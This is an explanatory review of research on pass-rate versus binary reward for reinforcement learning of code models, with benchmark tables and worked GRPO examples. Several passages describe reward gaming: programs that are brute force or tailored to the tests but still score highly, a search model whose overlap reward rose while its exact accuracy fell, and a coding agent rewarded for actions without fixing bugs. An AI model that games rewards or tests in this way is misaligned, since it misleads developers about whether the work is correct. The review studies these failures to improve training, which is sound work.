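Pass-rate reward got training started on the Manufactoria puzzle when binary reward could not, but on ordinary programming problems it has mostly sped up early training without producing a better final model.

### Faster at first, no better at the end

Li and colleagues compared pass-rate and binary reward on problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests. They trained three models on 3,521 problems and tested them on 403 later ones. Each run had 768 updates, and each update used 16 programs for each of 64 problems.

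They used GRPO for all three models and a second method, RLOO, for one of them. RLOO compares each program's reward with the average of the others in its group, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are the test results in percent:

| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
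| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, the two rewards perform about equally except on Qwen3-4B, where binary reward leads by 2.2 points. With 16 attempts, binary reward leads in all four rows. Two points is only about eight problems, and Li and colleagues report a single run for each combination, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance. The table is stronger evidence that pass-rate reward doesn't help than that it does harm.

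Pass-rate reward gave the DeepSeek model a clear early lead under GRPO. The lead was much smaller under RLOO, probably because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. If four programs pass 50%, 50%, 50% and 52% of the tests, the best one gets an advantage of +1.73 under GRPO but only +0.02 under RLOO.

The two GRPO runs of this model also learned to solve nearly the same training problems. They agreed on 97% of problems, where a problem counts as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test. Much of that agreement comes from easy problems that either run would solve, but the runs also failed mostly the same problems. The pass-rate run solved only 45 of the 819 problems that the binary run failed, and the binary run solved 52 of the 826 that the pass-rate run failed.

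Li and colleagues tried two refinements on the same model. Giving harder tests more weight resulted in 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. Using pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and binary reward for the other 512, much as in the Manufactoria experiment, resulted in 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as binary reward alone.

### When the wrong program scores highest

Pass-rate reward can favour a program that is further from a correct solution over one that is closer. Suppose a model writes four programs for one problem, and they pass 84%, 20%, 50% and 50% of the tests. The mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation about 0.23, so the GRPO advantages are about +1.46, −1.37, −0.04 and −0.04. If the first program uses brute force and will always be too slow on large inputs, while the second uses a sound method with one small bug, training reinforces the first and discourages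 the second.

Li and colleagues describe a real example, a grid problem in which each cell's answer is the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. A program that divides the full product by each cell has to keep all of that product's digits, because division doesn't work on remainders. For the cells 200, 100 and 3, the full product is 60,000, which leaves a remainder of 10,620. Dividing that remainder by 200 gives 53.1, but the right answer for the first cell is 300.

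A correct program multiplies the cells before and after each position, taking remainders along the way, so it doesn't need to divide. The program that used division passed more tests than a more promising program with a logical error, so it could receive a larger advantage.

Rescaling the reward doesn't solve this. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests a program passes before its first failure, so that early, easy tests matter less. Squaring the pass rates in the made-up group raises the brute-force program's advantage to +1.62. Any reward that depends only on the pass rate and rises with it ranks the four programs in the same order.

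### Does an update make a correct program more likely?

Li and colleagues tested the direction of training with a gradient probe:

1. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and selected problems where all 16 programs had failed at least one test.
2. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write solutions, and kept the 392 problems for which one passed every test.
3. They made one small GRPO update using only the 16 failed programs and their pass rates.
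4. They measured how much the update changed the log-probability of the correct program.

The correct program became barely more likely. When a reworded version of it was added to the group, the same kind of update clearly raised the correct program's probability under either reward. Without the added version, binary reward would have changed nothing, because every attempt had failed.

A short calculation shows what the near-zero result means. For a small update, the change in the correct program's log-probability is roughly

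$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_i A_i s_i$$

where η is the step size, $A_i$ is the advantage of program i, and $s_i$ measures how much a push towards program i also raises the correct program. The advantages in a group add up to zero. If every failed program were equally helpful, the effects would therefore cancel exactly. The update helps only if programs with higher pass rates also tend to have higher values of $s_i$. A result near zero suggests that the pass rate is a poor guide to which programs are helpful, or that the failed programs hardly differ in this respect.

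Li and colleagues also applied each program's update separately on 20 of the problems. In many groups, some updates made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely. They see this as evidence of conflict, but some cancellation is built into GRPO. An update that makes a program less likely also makes the correct solution less likely if the two share code, even when the program's low score is correct.

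The probe is also limited to one correct program and one update, although a problem can have many correct solutions and small gains can accumulate over several updates. The added program was a rewrite of the measured one, so a clear rise in that case is unsurprising. The probe also excludes groups that contain a correct program, where pass-rate reward may have produced some of its early lead.

### How often pass rates reward a bad approach

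To find out how common such mistakes are, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic, was tailored to the tests or was too slow.

In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds of program (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

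The 57.4% is less bad than it sounds, because a group counts if the reward misjudges just one program of each kind. If a reward independently gave each program the correct sign 80% of the time, about 69% of groups with eight helpful and eight harmful programs would still contain a conflict.

The figure also depends on which language model did the labelling. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share of problems with a conflict fell to between 21.5% and 26.6%, depending on the instructions. The original instructions told the judge each program's pass rate, and leaving that out lowered DeepSeek-R1's figure to 41.9%. The share of cases where the best harmful program came out ahead varied less, from 29% to 37% across all the judges and instructions.

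Li and colleagues don't report having human programmers check the labels, and some of the categories are debatable. For example, a slow program that gives only right answers counts as harmful, although a programmer might reasonably start from it and make it faster.

### Common near misses can crowd out rare solutions

Rewarding near misses could slow training even if the pass rate ranked every program correctly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that training can shift probability toward outputs with a mediocre reward and then stall for an arbitrarily long time.

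In the simplest version of their model, the score that determines an output's probability grows at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the model's average reward. Suppose that a model writes a correct program 1% of the time, a particular near miss 20% of the time and useless programs otherwise:

| Reward for the near miss | Average reward | Growth rate for the near miss | Growth rate for the correct program |
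|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | +0.094 | +0.0087 |
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.002 | +0.0099 |

With partial credit, the probability of the near miss grows about eleven times as fast as that of the correct program. With binary reward, the near miss becomes less likely, and the probability of the correct program grows slightly faster than it does with partial credit. This difference may be why training with pass-rate reward alone levelled off on the Manufactoria puzzle.

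The calculation assumes that training takes every possible output into account, however rare. Real training uses only a few samples, so at a success rate of 1%, the model would learn nothing from most groups under binary reward. Shang and colleagues therefore conclude that the best reward depends on what the model tends to produce at the start.

### Studies in which partial credit helped

Other experiments are more favourable to partial credit. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a model trained with pass-rate reward scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 59.2 for one trained with binary reward. It also reports higher average reward during training, but this is weak evidence because a program's pass rate is never lower than its binary reward.

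In *Beyond Binary*, Longwen Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the plain pass rate fails because easy tests outnumber hard ones. They tested Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of programming problems, and counted a test as easy if over 80% of the model's programs passed it. In 53% of the problems, more than nine in ten tests were already easy.

Say a problem has 90 easy tests and 10 hard ones. A program that passes every easy test and no hard one scores 0.90. Another that passes 80 easy tests and 8 hard ones scores 0.88, although it handles most of the hard cases. If the easy tests together counted as much as the hard ones, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.84. The method in *Beyond Binary* goes further and gives test j the weight

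$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of the model's current programs that pass the test, $\hat N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests are about equally hard, α sets the extra emphasis on hard tests, and δ is a small constant. This would often penalise brute-force programs, because the tests they fail tend to be the hard ones. The method also adds a separate reward for passing every test.

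Longwen Wang and colleagues let Qwen3-8B revise its program up to three times after seeing test results. These are its scores on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site:

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Binary | 31.6% |
| Plain pass rate | 29.4% |
| Reweighted tests only | 37.6% |
| Reward for passing every test only | 34.7% |
| Reweighted tests and reward for passing every test | 40.4% |

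The plain pass rate again did worse than binary reward. The full method did 8.8 points better, but about 3 points of that gain remained without any partial credit. Those points must come from other changes, such as a bonus for solving a problem in fewer turns. With a single attempt per problem, the full method beat binary reward by an average of only 1.3 points across six benchmarks.

It is unclear why the reweighting by Li and colleagues didn't help. They fixed each test's difficulty in advance using three models, while Longwen Wang and colleagues kept updating it from the model's own attempts. Li and colleagues also say their version approximates an earlier method whose details are not public.

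Shuhang Wang, Li and Cheng (2026), in *DHRCL*, add credit for other signs of progress. Their layered reward covers valid syntax, running without a crash, the pass rate, and similarity to the structure of a known solution. Training emphasises syntax first, then running, then correctness and structure. The table shows average scores across six benchmarks, with three runs of each method:

| Model | Binary | Pass rate | Reweighted tests | Layered |
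|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.1 | 43.6 | 44.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.7 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

The plain pass rate beat binary reward by about half a point at every size. A gain that small could easily go undetected in single runs like those of Li and colleagues, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. They do disagree about Qwen3-4B, where Li and colleagues found a loss of 2.2 points, but they used different training problems and several different training settings. Both studies found that pass-rate reward sped up training. On Qwen3-8B, it reached the binary run's final level in 21% fewer steps.

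The layered reward's larger gain came mainly with fewer broken programs. On Qwen3-8B, the share of programs with syntax errors, crashes or timeouts was 6.5 percentage points lower than with binary reward. The share of correct programs was 2.4 points higher, and the share that ran but gave wrong answers was 4.1 points higher. Much of the improvement was therefore a shift from broken programs to near misses.

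Rewarding structural similarity to a known solution addresses the complaint that the pass rate ignores a program's method. Removing this part of the reward lowered the average from 50.3 to 49.7. The similarity reward requires a known solution to every training problem, and it could penalise a correct program that takes a different approach.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) makes a general case for continuous rewards, which can take any value in a range and so still provide a signal when every answer in a group is wrong. In one of Verma's runs on hard competition mathematics with binary reward, about 70% of the training steps contained no correct answer, so the model learned nothing from them.

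Verma also gives examples of partial credit going wrong. A model that answered questions by searching kept an average word-overlap score of 0.50 while its share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A coding model trained on SWE-bench earned extra reward for actions such as running commands and changing files. This kept training stable, but the model didn't learn to fix more bugs. Verma considers binary reward adequate when the model already succeeds sometimes, which is close to what Li and colleagues found.

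### Why switching rewards worked on Manufactoria

Switching from pass-rate to binary reward helped in Sun and colleagues' experiments but not in Li and colleagues'. The two studies differed in starting success rate, variety of problems and tests.

The untrained model never solved the Manufactoria puzzles, so binary reward had nothing to reinforce. Li and colleagues' binary run, by contrast, eventually solved 77% of its training problems at least once, so it had successes to reinforce. A second experiment by Sun and colleagues also suggests that the starting success rate matters. On a puzzle family that the model could solve occasionally, 100 steps of pass-rate reward before the switch to binary reward led to faster and steadier progress than binary reward alone.

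Binary reward produces a similar pattern outside programming. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that 1,000 steps of binary reward raised a video model's success on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle where the player connects coloured dots, success went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

But the starting rate can't explain everything. Li and colleagues' training set included hundreds of problems that the run with binary reward never solved, and the run with pass-rate reward solved few of them.

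The variety of problems may explain why. The Manufactoria training puzzles all asked for the same kind of factory with a different colour pattern, so solving one helped with the rest. Ordinary programming problems need many different algorithms, and solving one may not help much with the next. Each problem also came up less often, about nine times in the binary phase of Li and colleagues' two-stage run. Each Manufactoria puzzle came up about 29 times during the 450-step plateau before the model's success rate jumped. Some of Li and colleagues' hard problems might have needed longer training.

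Whether partial credit helps probably also depends on the tests. In the worked example for the puzzle pattern BRRR, each repair to the program raised its pass rate, so the reward led towards a correct program. On the grid problem, the division method earned a high pass rate, but a correct program required a different method.

A narrow set of problems isn't enough to make pass-rate reward work, since it failed on PREPEND, another family of closely related Manufactoria puzzles. Raising the pass rate apparently also has to lead all the way to a solution that the model can find.

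No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time. Sun and colleagues' DELTA collection could be used for one such test, because it includes five families of contest problems, each with about 500 problems that all rely on a single algorithm. Researchers could choose a family that a model always fails, compare binary reward with the two-stage method, and then repeat the comparison on an equally hard mixture of families. If the two-stage method helped only on the single family, variety would be the main reason for the conflicting results. If it failed on both, the tests or the model's ability would be more likely explanations.

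### Which reward to use

Until then, the choice rests on results from a few models, most of them with 4 to 14 billion weights:

| Conditions | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Most groups contain both correct and incorrect programs | Binary reward |
| Correct programs are rare, and the problems are closely related | A short pass-rate phase, then binary reward |
| The model never succeeds, but repairs to its programs steadily raise the pass rate | A pass-rate phase until correct programs appear, then binary reward |
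| The model never succeeds, and the problems need many different methods | Easier related problems, with binary reward |
| Many programs have syntax errors or crash | Some credit for valid code that runs |
| Easy tests greatly outnumber hard ones | Reweighted tests plus a reward for passing them all |

When a model never succeeds, adding easier problems is the best-supported remedy. Prakash and Buvanesh found that it worked on their path-finding puzzle where other remedies failed, but they caution that the result may not carry over to programming.

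A developer can check most of these conditions before training by sampling 16 or more programs for each problem. The samples show how many problems have at least one successful program and how many programs crash. The developer can also read some of the failed programs with high pass rates to see whether they use a workable method. If most are brute force or special cases, pass-rate reward is likely to push the model away from correct solutions.

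A single reward can also shift from encouraging partial success to encouraging only exact success, without a planned switch. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write formal descriptions of what programs should do, gives fixed rewards for partial progress. A partly correct attempt therefore gets a positive advantage when few attempts in its group are fully correct and a negative one when many are.

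The same idea could apply to pass rates. Suppose a fully correct program earns 1 and any other earns a tenth of its pass rate. In a group where eight programs score 0 and eight near misses score 0.098, GRPO still gives the near misses an advantage of +1, because it divides by the standard deviation. If one of the near misses were correct instead, its advantage would be +3.79 and the others would each get −0.03. This would stop near misses from competing with a correct program, but it would still favour brute force whenever every attempt fails.

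Whichever reward they choose, developers should compare runs by the share of new problems solved completely, with one attempt and with several. Average training reward isn't comparable between methods, and measuring only pass@1 would have missed most of the gap that Li and colleagues found at 16 attempts. None of these rewards can make up for weak tests, because they all give the full reward for correctness to a wrong program that passes every test.
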